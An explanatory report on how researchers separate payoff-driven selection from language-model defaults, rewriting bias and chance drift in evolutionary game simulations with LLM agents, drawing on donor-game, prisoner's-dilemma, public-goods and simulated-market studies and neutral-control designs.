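# Telling selection effects from model bias in evolutionary simulations with language-model agents

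## How does an evolutionary simulation with language-model agents work?

An evolutionary simulation is a computer program that follows a population of strategies over many generations. Agents play a game, each agent's strategy earns a payoff, and strategies that earn more leave more copies. The method comes from evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced to biology in the 1970s. They equated the payoff in a game with reproductive success, so they did not have to assume that the players reason. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish a genetic reading of such models, in which successful types have more offspring, from a cultural reading, in which individuals imitate more successful individuals.

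The agents in a classical simulation follow simple rules, such as "do whatever your opponent did last time". More recently, researchers have replaced these agents with language models such as Claude or GPT, which produce text in reply to a written instruction called a prompt. A strategy is then a piece of text that the model both writes and acts on. Researchers use these simulations to study whether populations of AI agents would become more cooperative, more selfish or less accurate under competition.

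A language model has habits from its training, though, which make the outcome hard to interpret. If generosity spreads in such a population, it may be because generous agents earned more, because the model tends to write generous strategies regardless of what they earn, or because of luck.

### One generation

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses the donor game, in which one player gives up some of a resource and another receives twice that amount. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, start with ten units each. A system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads first) gives them the rules and their goal, which is to hold as many units as possible at the end. Each agent then writes its own strategy in one sentence. One GPT-4o agent, for instance, planned to give 20% in the first round, then to give more to recipients who had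 last donated over half of their holdings and less to those who had donated under half.

Twelve rounds follow. Before each donation, the program shows the donor its strategy, both players' holdings, and a short history of what the recipient and its earlier partners gave. The model reasons briefly and then states how much to give. If both players hold ten units and the donor gives five, the donor drops to five and the recipient rises to twenty, which raises the pair's total from twenty to twenty-five. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can gain from generosity only if later partners see it and reward it.

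At the end of each generation, the program ranks the agents by their holdings, keeps the top six and discards the rest. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and are prompted to modify these strategies to create their own. The six survivors and six newcomers then play the next generation, and the cycle runs for ten generations.

Payoff is an imperfect measure of a strategy even in a game this simple, because an agent that receives in the last round tends to finish ahead of one that gives. Vallinder and Hughes therefore ran the game twice in each generation, so that every agent received in the last round once, and ranked agents by their average payoff over the two games.

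Other researchers pass on different things. In the simulated market of Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, the inherited text is the system prompt itself, and rewritten copies of profitable agents' prompts replace agents that go bankrupt. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who pass on only two labels: which model they use, and whether they tell it to be "Collective" or "Selfish". In each generation a user looks at one random peer and copies the peer's labels with probability

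p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·d)),

where d is the peer's payoff minus the user's own and β sets how strongly payoffs matter. Willis and colleagues used β = 1 and scaled payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. A user therefore copies an equally successful peer half the time. The probability is about 73% when the peer has the highest possible payoff and the user the lowest, and about 27% when the positions are reversed. Success helps a strategy spread under this rule, but a good deal is left to luck.

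### Variation, inheritance, selection and the alternatives

Vallinder and Hughes, like Pilgrim and colleagues, take their conditions for evolution from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Agents must differ in their strategies (variation), new agents must resemble the ones they learned from (inheritance), and some variants must spread more than others. In the donor game, variation comes from sampling. The model picks its words partly at random, so twelve identical prompts yield twelve different strategies. Selection is copying or survival that depends on payoff, so that higher-earning strategies leave more copies.

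Populations also change without selection. Drift is change caused by chance in which agents are copied or heard. In a group of twelve, a few chance pairings can permanently remove a good strategy. Drift can also carry a variant to fixation, the state in which it has replaced all the others.

Two further causes come from the model. A model default is what a language model tends to choose or write in response to a given prompt before any selection has acted. A rewriting bias is a systematic shift in a trait each time a model rewrites or passes on a strategy, which biologists would call mutation bias. If every newcomer makes the advice it receives slightly more generous before using it, donations will climb over ten generations even when generous agents earn no more than stingy ones. A default can explain a high starting level, while a rewriting bias can produce the kind of steady trend that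 a researcher would also expect from selection.

### Where the model can shape the result

The language model writes the first strategies. In a public goods game, players choose whether to pay into a shared pot. When Willis and colleagues asked language models for "Collective" strategies for this game, the strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68% of the time and those from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 39%.

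The language model usually chooses the agents' moves as well. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) had groups of sixteen agents search a grid for a hidden high-scoring point. The task had no generations. The agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and they chose the exact centre of the grid first in 7,677 of 7,680 cases.

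Then the model rewrites what the next generation inherits. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed all payoffs, the agents' arithmetic accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, although the rise was not statistically significant with ten runs.

In some designs the model also chooses whom to copy. He and colleagues counted an agent as copying when it picked a point within three cells of a neighbour's previous pick. The correlation between how often an agent copied and how much it earned was 0.25 for the language model and 0.87 to 0.90 for agents that followed an explicit statistical search rule. They concluded that the language model copied positions with little regard to payoff. Part of the gap may come from the shared start, since agents that merely stay near the centre also count as copying one another. But the correlation reached only 0.42 when a prompt told the agents to open at random, so the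 shared start probably does not explain the whole gap.

Simulations differ in how many of these openings they leave. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares rule-based agents and language-model agents that harvest a shared resource. The rule-based agents copy peers using a payoff formula much like the one above. The language-model agents receive descriptions of peers' actions and outcomes, and the model determines how this information affects their behavior.

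| Simulation | First strategies | Moves | Changes in copying | Choice of whom to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Model writes them | Model | Model modifies survivors' advice | Fixed rule: top half |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Model rewrites one seed prompt | Model | Model rewrites the parent's prompt | Fixed rule: random draw from the five most profitable |
| Willis and colleagues | Model writes them and turns them into code | The code | Random label changes; fresh strategy from a stored pool | Fixed payoff formula |
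| Gupta and colleagues (language-model agents) | Researchers set an altruistic or selfish start | Model | Model, while reading about peers | Model, while reading about peers |

Willis and colleagues give the model the least scope to influence the outcome once evolution has begun. An agent that changes its labels draws a new strategy from a pool that the model wrote beforehand, so a rewriting bias cannot build up over generations. The model's defaults remain in the pool and determine which strategies selection can act on. Gupta and colleagues give the model the most scope. They note that the outcome depends on the model's biases and on the design of the prompts. Their setup also has no separate copying rule that a researcher could switch off. Making learning ignore payoffs would require removing them from the text that the agents read, which also changes the prompt.

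### The effect of selection as a difference between two runs

A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate selection, because drift and rewriting bias also act between the first generation and the last. The useful comparison is with what would have happened otherwise. The effect of selection is the difference between a run in which copying depends on payoff and a run in which it does not, all else equal:

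effect of selection = (average final trait with payoff-dependent copying) − (average final trait with payoff-blind copying).

Suppose donations start at 40% of holdings and rise to 70% when the richest agents survive, but only to 60% when survivors are chosen at random. Selection then accounts for ten points of the thirty-point rise, and the model's rewriting probably accounts for most of the rest. These figures have to be averages over many repetitions, since any single pair of runs will differ by chance.

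A neutral control is a run that keeps variation and inheritance but makes copying independent of payoff. Traulsen and Hauert's copying rules express this exactly with a number w, the intensity of selection, which has the same role as β in the formula above. At w = 0, an agent copies a peer half the time, whatever either has earned, and the population changes by drift alone. When w is very large, an agent always copies a peer that has earned more and never one that has earned less.

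To keep all else equal, the two runs need the same model, game, population size, starting strategies and prompts. They also need the same number of rewrites, because a rewriting bias accumulates with each one. Agents in the donor game read in their prompt that the best-performing half will survive to the next generation, and this may well change how they play, whether or not it is true. A neutral control for that game would have to keep this sentence in the prompt and change only how survivors are chosen. Pilgrim and colleagues avoided this problem by never telling their agents about payments or bankruptcy.

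The difference also depends on the model used. Selection can only spread strategies that exist, so if a model never writes a stingy strategy, stinginess cannot spread, however high its payoff would be. A small effect of selection may mean that different strategies earned similar payoffs, or that the model wrote nearly identical strategies.

### Two senses of "selection"

Not all papers use "selection" to mean payoff-dependent copying. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) studies agents that try to agree on a name for an object, and defines selection as "systematic asymmetry that favors one outcome over another". If GPT-4o leans slightly towards one name and a large population keeps settling on it, that counts as selection under this definition, even though the experiment has no payoffs.

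This broader usage has a long history in the study of human culture. As *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* recounts, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman defined cultural selection in 1981 as the differential reproductive success of cultural traits, alongside cultural drift, the role of chance. Under this definition, a trait can succeed simply because people like it. Accordingly, in *Cultural selection drives the evolution of human communication systems*, Tamariz, Ellison and colleagues (2014) studied a laboratory game played in groups of eight people and counted a preference for better communicative variants as cultural selection.

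This usage is valid, because the reason a trait is copied makes no difference to its spread. But it gives one name to a model's own preferences and the pressure of payoffs, which a researcher running an evolutionary simulation needs to separate. From here on, this report uses "selection" only for payoff-dependent copying, "model default" for a model's preference for certain choices, and "rewriting bias" for its tendency to alter strategies in a certain direction.

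Even the broader usage of "selection" usually excludes rewriting bias. *Culture without copying or selection* distinguishes biases in what gets passed on, which act as selection, from systematic changes made during transmission, which are a source of new variation. A population could become more polite through selection, if its agents prefer to pass on polite strategies, or through rewriting bias, if agents make every strategy a little politer each time they pass it on.

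### What chance alone predicts

The probabilities of change under drift can be calculated exactly in the simplest case, where each of N agents holds one of two variants, A or B, and i of them hold A. At each step, the program picks one agent at random to copy and one at random to replace, regardless of payoff or variant. The number of agents holding A rises by one if the program copies an A and replaces a B, which has probability (i/N) × ((N−i)/N). It falls by one in the opposite case, which has the same probability.

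Write f(i) for the chance that A eventually takes over. Since gains and losses are equally likely, f(i) must be the average of f(i−1) and f(i+1), which makes f a straight line. It starts at f(0) = 0, because a lost variant cannot return, and ends at f(N) = 1. Therefore

f(i) = i/N.

Under neutral copying, a variant's chance of fixation equals its starting share, because each founder is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole final population. A strategy that 4 of 12 agents hold at the start will therefore take over in one third of runs. Traulsen and Hauert show that the result holds for any step-by-step process of this kind in which a variant is equally likely to gain or lose ground at every point before fixation.

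Winning most runs doesn't show that a variant has an advantage if it started in the majority. If 8 of 12 agents begin as cooperators, the probability that drift alone would make cooperation take over in all five runs of an experiment is (2/3)^5, or about 13%. If only 4 of the 12 began as cooperators, that probability would be about 0.4%, and chance would be a poor explanation for five wins.

Small advantages are hard to detect this way. If A is 10% more likely to gain an agent than to lose one at every step, its chance of taking over from a start of 4 agents out of 12 is about 47% by Traulsen and Hauert's general formula, compared with 33% without the advantage. Five or ten runs are too few to distinguish these probabilities reliably.

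The rule assumes that strategies are copied exactly, which language models seldom do. In the donor game, each newcomer reads the advice of all six survivors and writes a new strategy, so a strategy has no single parent and the population may never hold just one variant. Random changes have a similar effect in the simulation by Willis and colleagues, where populations fluctuate around a typical mix without reaching fixation.

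A rewriting bias undermines the prediction more directly. If a model turns A into B more often than B into A, B will tend to dominate from any starting share, even when both earn the same. A result far from i/N is therefore evidence against pure drift, but without a neutral control, a researcher cannot tell whether payoffs or the model's rewriting moved the population.

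## What does changing the model show?

The simplest way to check a language model's influence on a simulation is to repeat the simulation with a different model. If the game, payoffs, prompts and copying rule stay the same and the outcome changes, the model must have contributed to the outcome.

### Three models in the donor game

Vallinder and Hughes made this comparison by running the donor game five times each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. They measured cooperation by the average number of units that agents held after the last round. Donations raise this average because recipients get double what donors give up. If every donor always gave everything, it would reach 30,720.

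No population came close to that, but the models differed greatly. In the runs that Vallinder and Hughes plotted, the best Claude populations reached several thousand units, while Gemini's stayed in the hundreds and GPT-4o's in the tens. Cooperation took hold in three of the five Claude runs. Several Gemini runs improved and then collapsed. All five GPT-4o runs declined. If each run were equally likely to rise or fall, that would happen only about 3% of the time, so drift alone is a poor explanation.

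Vallinder and Hughes then looked more closely at the best run for each model. The average share of holdings that agents donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and by 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. They considered three explanations:

- Claude's first strategies were more generous. This was true, although Gemini's were not far behind.
- Claude's agents were better at withholding donations from stingy partners, so that generous agents survived more often. Survivors were more generous than discarded agents in six generations of the Claude run and in two of the GPT-4o run, but Vallinder and Hughes call this effect "quite weak".
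- The models changed the strategies in different directions when they wrote new ones. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous.

The third explanation is a rewriting bias, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not rule it out. To test it, they would have needed to compare new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. Most strategies in this game respond to what partners have given, so a newcomer may look generous only because it meets generous partners. Pilgrim and colleagues cite this gap as a reason for including a neutral control in their market simulation.

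Luck in the first generation may also have mattered. The two Claude runs that failed began with average donations of 44% and 47%, and the three that succeeded began at 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation collapses if it starts below some threshold. The evidence is weak, because even if starting donations had no effect, the two failed runs would have the two lowest starts one time in ten.

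Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found part of it reversed among four newer models in a different game, where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative.

### What a swap leaves open

The donor-game comparison shows that the result depends on the model, but swapping the model changes the first strategies, the donations and the rewriting of strategies all at once. It also changes how newcomers use the survivors' scores. Newcomers running on one model might copy the top scorer closely, while those running on another might ignore the scores.

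A swap also can't show how much of the difference comes from selection. Write S for a model's average outcome when copying depends on payoff, N for its average outcome in a neutral control, and E = S − N for the effect of selection. The difference between models A and B is then

S_A − S_B = (N_A − N_B) + (E_A − E_B).

Suppose populations of model A end up donating 70% and populations of model B 20%. If the neutral runs ended at 65% and 15%, selection added five points for both models, and the fifty-point difference between them came from the models' own tendencies. If both neutral runs ended at 40%, selection raised donations by thirty points for model A and lowered them by twenty for model B. Swapping the model gives the same fifty-point difference in both cases, so it can't distinguish them without the neutral runs.

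When Vallinder and Hughes changed the multiplier on donations from 2 to 1.5 or 3, cooperation still rose with Claude, fell with GPT-4o and changed little with Gemini, so the direction of the trend depended more on the model than on the size of the gains from cooperation. In another experiment, they let donors spend units to take units away from a recipient. Gemini agents did so in 14.29% of encounters and Claude agents in 0.06%, and average holdings fell substantially with Gemini but rose somewhat with Claude. At least part of the difference between models therefore seems to arise during play.

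A researcher could go further by swapping one job at a time, for example by letting Claude play while GPT-4o rewrites the strategies, and then the reverse. If donations varied with the rewriting model rather than the playing model, rewriting would be the main cause. Other researchers have used a simpler method and removed some of the model's jobs.

### Leaving the copying to ordinary code

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, let the models play but not write or rewrite strategies. The game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player 0. The populations had 24 agents, some running on language models and others following classic rules such as "copy your opponent's last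 move". After each of five phases, a formula set the new number of agents of each type:

new number = old number × (type's average score ÷ mean score of all types)².

The program then rounded the result and adjusted the total back to 24. A type with two agents would grow to three if its score were 20% above the mean (2 × 1.2² = 2.88), but stay at two if its score were 10% above the mean (2 × 1.1² = 2.42).

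Copies in this design are exact, so rewriting bias cannot occur. If agents running on one model multiply and agents running on another die out, the cause must be how the models played, including any luck in their matches. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores. Claude 3 Haiku was the quickest to forgive. But the researchers ran each tournament only once, so it is hard to say how often the same types would win again.

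Another approach is to have the model write strategies in advance and then leave both play and copying to ordinary code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had a single model, Kimi K2, write programs under three different instructions: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or maximise it using deception where useful. They measured how well each type did against each other type, and put the average payoffs into the replicator equation, a standard mean-field model:

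rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is type i's share of the population, fᵢ is its expected payoff, and f̄ is the population's average payoff. Types that earn more than average increase their share, and there is no chance or mutation.

The plain payoff maximisers always took over in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on where it started. Unlike a model swap, this comparison keeps the model the same and changes the game, so it shows how much the outcome depends on the game.

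Writing strategies in advance also prevents the experiment from showing how a model would respond to what it sees other agents doing.

### 512 users and three games

Willis and colleagues apply this approach to 512 simulated users, who copy their peers' model and attitude labels with imitation strength β = 1. Each label also has a 0.25% chance per generation of changing at random, which produces about two or three random changes per generation across the population.

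These random changes are uniform, so they favour no label. This is the main advantage over the donor game, where nobody knows which way the model's rewriting pushes. Without selection, the long-run average share of Collective users should be 50%, so any lasting departure from 50% must come from payoffs.

The users played the public goods game and two others, in groups of 4 or 64. In the collective risk game, everyone gains if at least half of the group contributes. In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that shrinks if they take too much. Willis and colleagues also varied the imitation strength. The table gives the average share of Collective users.

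| Imitation strength | Public goods, groups of 4 | Collective risk, groups of 4 | Common resource, groups of 4 | Public goods, groups of 64 | Collective risk, groups of 64 | Common resource, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% | 26% | 61% | 23% | 24% | 36% |
| 1 | 40% | 19% | 54% | 10% | 9% | 20% |
| 4 | 18% | 24% | 12% | 4% | 3% | 6% |

The middle row comes from runs with sixteen games per generation and the other rows from runs with four, but Willis and colleagues found that the number of games made little difference.

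In groups of 64, the Collective share was below 50% in every game and fell further as payoffs mattered more, as one would expect if selection were the cause. In groups of 4, the results were mixed, and in two games the Collective share was slightly above 50% when selection was weak.

However, the attitude label can be misleading about how well a population shares a resource. In the common resource game with groups of 4, the Collective share fell from 61% under the weakest selection to 12% under the strongest. Yet the total payoff rose from 83% to 94% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. This happened because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's Selfish strategies, which had taken over, often begin by cooperating and do well together in small groups.

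### Twelve agents with known starting shares

Zúñiga Bolívar used a much smaller population, so could compare the results directly with what drift predicts. The method comes from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, by Richard Willis and three co-authors (2025). Each model wrote 25 Aggressive, 25 Cooperative and 25 Neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into code. The strategies then played matches of 1,000 rounds.

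Twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes, went through a Moran process. It follows the same steps as the neutral copying described earlier, except that the program is more likely to copy agents that earn more. There is no mutation, so every run ends in fixation. An agent draws a new strategy of its attitude for each match, so selection acts on the attitude rather than on any single strategy.

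Under drift alone, an attitude's chance of fixation equals its starting share. Aggressive agents would therefore win 33% of runs from a balanced start (four agents of each attitude) and 67% from an 8:2:2 start (eight Aggressive agents and two of each other attitude). The table gives the share of runs they won when the models wrote strategies from a plain description of the game. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10% chance of flipping. The last two rows come from the 2025 study.

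| Model | Balanced start | Balanced start, noise | 8:2:2 start | 8:2:2 start, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from drift alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |

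Zúñiga Bolívar ran each condition 500 times, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points, so the four newer models' results without noise are far below what drift would produce. Claude's Aggressive agents began as two thirds of the population but won only 12% of runs. Since no model rewrote anything during these runs, selection must have removed the Aggressive agents.

Noise brought the results much closer to the starting shares, probably because an accidental defection can set off retaliation between agents that would otherwise cooperate. Zúñiga Bolívar also asked for strategies in two other ways, by disguising the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation and by having the model criticise and revise its own strategy. With noise and an 8:2:2 start, Gemini 2.5 Flash's Aggressive agents won 77% and 73% of runs under these two methods, so selection favoured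 them. Several other combinations ended between 63% and 70%, too close to the 67% starting share to rule out drift.

Zúñiga Bolívar reports that, with a balanced start and no noise, Cooperative was the most common winner in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. But Neutral strategies often behave almost exactly like Cooperative ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two cooperated with each other 99% of the time, earned nearly the same, and each won 49% of runs. Once the Aggressive agents are gone, drift decides between the two, so which of them wins more often means little. The low success of Aggressive agents relative to their starting share is better evidence that selection favoured cooperation. Cooperative beat Neutral most clearly with GPT-5.4 Mini and self-revised strategies, where it won 70% of runs and Neutral won 26%.

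The 500 runs measure how much chance affects the copying of strategies, but not how much it affects which strategies a model writes. All runs for a given model and prompt used the same 75 strategies, and a second set from the same model might give different results. Each model also turned its own strategies into code, so a difference between models could reflect programming skill as well as strategic preferences. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests using one model to write the code for all the others, which would remove this problem.

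The design can greatly affect a model's results. GPT-4o's donor-game populations became less generous in all five runs, but in this design its Aggressive agents won only 14% of runs from a balanced start. The reason could be that the games differ or that only the donor game involves rewriting.

### Do newer models produce more cooperative populations?

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the newer models are still biased towards cooperation and notes that this appears to conflict with a finding by Willis and colleagues. In a February 2026 version of their study, they reported that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for the group when agents put their own gain first.

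Differences in what the studies measured explain much of the conflict. The February version compared six models by the total payoff of groups with different shares of strategies written under selfish instructions. In groups made up mostly of such strategies, two older models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, did better than Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. But Mistral wrote almost the same strategies whether the prompt asked for exploitation or for the collective good. In the public goods game, the standardised distance between its two sets of strategies was 0.1, compared with 1.4 for Claude. Mistral's "selfish" groups therefore did well at least partly because the model had not followed the instruction. The revised version covers only three recent models and no longer compares old with new.

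Zúñiga Bolívar's data agree with the February result on this point. Claude Sonnet 4.6's Aggressive strategies never cooperated with one another and earned 1 point per round, the payoff for mutual defection. A population of selfishly instructed agents can do very badly even if selection would rarely produce such a population.

The two studies still differ in which attitude wins, most sharply for GPT-5.4 Mini, which appears in both. Its Aggressive agents won 2% of balanced runs in the prisoner's dilemma without noise. Among the 512 users, in groups of 64 with β = 1, its Selfish strategies grew from about a sixth of the population to 66% in the public goods game and 79% in the collective risk game.

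The game is the most likely explanation. GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies defect nearly all the time in the prisoner's dilemma and frequently in the group games. Defecting this often is a bad policy against a single opponent over 1,000 rounds, because exploiting a cooperator once earns two extra points but loses far more if the opponent retaliates for the rest of the match. In the group games, players see how many others cooperated but not which ones, so they cannot punish a defector without also hurting everyone else.

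Larger groups make this worse. In the public goods game, the pot doubles and the n players share it equally, so a player who contributes one unit gets 2/n back. The net cost of cooperating is 0.5 units in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. This fits the results of Willis and colleagues, in which the Collective share at β = 1 fell from 40% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 64, with the same models and copying rule.

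Population size probably does not explain the difference. Drift is weaker among 512 users than among 12 agents, so payoffs decide the outcome more reliably. Under the plain prompt and without noise, the Cooperative strategies of all four newer models earned more than the Aggressive ones against every type of opponent. A larger population should therefore have made Aggressive agents even less successful in the prisoner's dilemma.

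The way the models wrote their strategies is harder to rule out. Both studies had models describe strategies in words and then turn them into code, but they used different prompts and attitudes. Zúñiga Bolívar's balanced start also included a Neutral group that mostly cooperated, so about two thirds of the agents were cooperators in practice.

The choice of competitors matters too. Each of Zúñiga Bolívar's populations used only one model, while Willis and colleagues put several into one population. In the February version of their paper, Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies won all 100 simulations of the public goods game, in both small and large groups. In the revised version, Claude's Selfish strategies made up only 26% of the population in groups of 4 and 6% in groups of 64. The rival models, the prompts and the copying rule had all changed between versions, so the drop is weak evidence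 about Claude itself. Running one study's stored strategies in the other's games would separate the effect of the game from the effect of how the strategies were written, without any new model output.

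## What happens when selection is switched off?

To find out how much of a trend comes from selection when a model keeps rewriting the strategies, a researcher can run the same simulation again with copying that ignores payoff. This neutral control still contains rewriting bias and drift. Drift has no preferred direction, so it largely averages out over many runs, and most of the remaining trend comes from rewriting. Swapping models shows that the model matters, and exact copying rules remove rewriting altogether, but neither measures how much selection contributes while the model is rewriting strategies.

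### Building a neutral control

Only two rules of the simulation change. The program removes agents at random, and it picks the parents of new agents at random from the whole population. Both changes are necessary. If removal is random but new agents still learn from the richest agents, strategies that earn more still leave more copies.

Switching off the payments to remove selection may also stop the model from rewriting prompts. In the market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, agents leave only when they go bankrupt. Without fines or charges, no agent would go bankrupt, no newcomers would arrive, and the model would never rewrite a prompt. The population would stay the same, but only because rewriting had stopped. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore replaced two randomly chosen agents in every round of their neutral runs.

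Payoffs can also affect the next generation through the text that agents read. Newcomers in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game see the survivors' scores, so a model could still favour the top scorer's strategy even if the program chose the survivors at random. A neutral version of that game would have to hide the scores or attach them to the wrong strategies.

A simpler test repeatedly rewrites one text instead of simulating a population. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) does this with computer programs. However, this test leaves out the role of chance in which members of a population get copied.

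### A market with and without selection

Pilgrim and colleagues ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking turned off, and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, all 20 received the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. To create the first population, Claude rewrote a plain two-sentence prompt 20 times. The rewriting instruction allowed changes to structure, framing and constraints, and did not mention accuracy, length or success. Claude followed the same instruction when writing the prompt for each later newcomer.

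Agents in both markets began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. The accuracy market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. The token market ignored errors and charged one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) of output. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program chose a survivor at random from the five with the highest profit per round and replaced the bankrupt agent with a rewritten copy of that survivor's prompt.

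The pressure at the start was about equally strong in the two markets. At 37% accuracy, an average agent in the accuracy market loses 215 units a round (100 − 0.63 × 500). At 309 tokens per answer, an average agent in the token market loses 209. Either would go bankrupt in its fifth round. But an agent in the accuracy market breaks even once it gets 80% of problems right, while one in the token market breaks even only at 100 tokens per answer, and the token-market populations still averaged 160 at the end. This probably explains why the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents per round on average and the token market 1.99.

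The agents and the rewriting model had no access to the market's rules, and the agents had no feedback or memory. The agents therefore could not adapt on purpose, and the two markets could make the populations differ only by changing which prompts survived and were copied.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each of the three conditions ten times, using the same ten random seeds, so every accuracy run had a matching token run and neutral run with the same 25 problems.

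| | Accuracy market | Token market | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, round 1 to round 25 | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the final population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

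The prompts changed accordingly. Late prompts in the accuracy market include instructions to work step by step and double-check. A late prompt in the token market begins by describing the agent as "a silent calculator".

### Runs as the unit of analysis

Ten runs of 20 agents give 200 final agents per condition, but far fewer than 200 independent observations. Agents in the same run share ancestors, and they all face the same problem, which may happen to be easy or hard. If the results of any two agents in a run have a correlation of ρ, then n agents tell a researcher as much about the average as

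n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents would. With 20 agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. An analysis that counted all 200 agents separately would make chance differences between runs look like solid findings. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore reduced each run to one value per measure and compared ten values with ten.

The comparison uses the Mann-Whitney statistic U. Ten runs from one condition and ten from another make 100 pairs, and U is the number of pairs in which the run from the first condition has the higher value, with ties counting as half. If the condition makes no difference, U should be near 50.

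Accuracy runs finished with higher accuracy than neutral runs in 84 of 100 pairs (p = 0.041). Token runs did so in 4 pairs (p = 0.005), and they never finished with higher token use than neutral runs (p = 0.002). Accuracy runs finished with higher token use in 67 pairs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.212). These p-values are corrected for the 12 tests in the study.

Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four market changes to selection: the rise in accuracy in the accuracy market, and the falls in accuracy and token use in the token market. The exception is the rise in token use in the accuracy market. The before-and-after difference was significant (p = 0.016), and without the neutral runs a researcher would probably have attributed it to selection. But token use also rose without selection, and the two rises could not be distinguished with ten runs, although selection may still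 have contributed to the rise in the accuracy market.

### A trait that nobody priced

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though wrong answers carried no penalty. Claude does much better on these problems when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 among the neutral agents alone, so selection did not create the link. Prompts that suppressed the steps saved money and, as a side effect, lowered accuracy. Biologists call traits linked in this way correlated traits.

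Traits can also spread together by chance. When one founder's descendants take over, every quirk of its prompt spreads with them, whether or not it helped them survive. In eight of the ten token runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder. But chance should raise accuracy in some runs and lower it in others, and accuracy rose in none of the ten.

Researchers with only one or two populations can't directly check whether a difference arose by chance, so they have to estimate the risk. In *A new mouse model of ADHD for medication development*, the researchers compared mice bred for high activity with a control line. They calculated how far the two lines could drift apart on each trait by chance, given the inbreeding, the trait's heritability and the number of families measured. They treated only differences beyond that range as likely effects of selection.

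### How much of the 57-point gain came from selection?

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market and by 29 points without selection. By simple subtraction, selection accounts for 28 points, or about half of the gain. In the token market, accuracy fell by 27 points, so the same subtraction gives an effect of −56 points. By this estimate, a before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of selection by a factor of about two in the accuracy market and understates it by about half in the token market.

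These numbers are unreliable because the conditions replaced agents at different rates. Each newcomer has one more rewrite in its ancestry than its parent, so if the program replaces r of N agents per round, the average number of rewrites since the founders grows by about r/N per round. After 25 rounds, the average is 2.5 in the neutral runs (25 × 2 / 20) and 0.9 in the accuracy market (25 × 0.74 / 20). If every rewrite raised accuracy by the same amount, rewriting would have added about 11 points in the accuracy market instead of 29, and selection would have added 46.

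Pilgrim and colleagues set turnover in the neutral runs to match or exceed turnover in the markets. This is cautious for the accuracy market, since extra rewriting gives model bias more chances to produce changes that look like selection. In the token market, bias and selection pushed in opposite directions, so extra rewriting could have widened the gap between the neutral and market runs and made selection look stronger. But turnover there was almost the same as in the neutral runs, so the difference in turnover affects this comparison much less.

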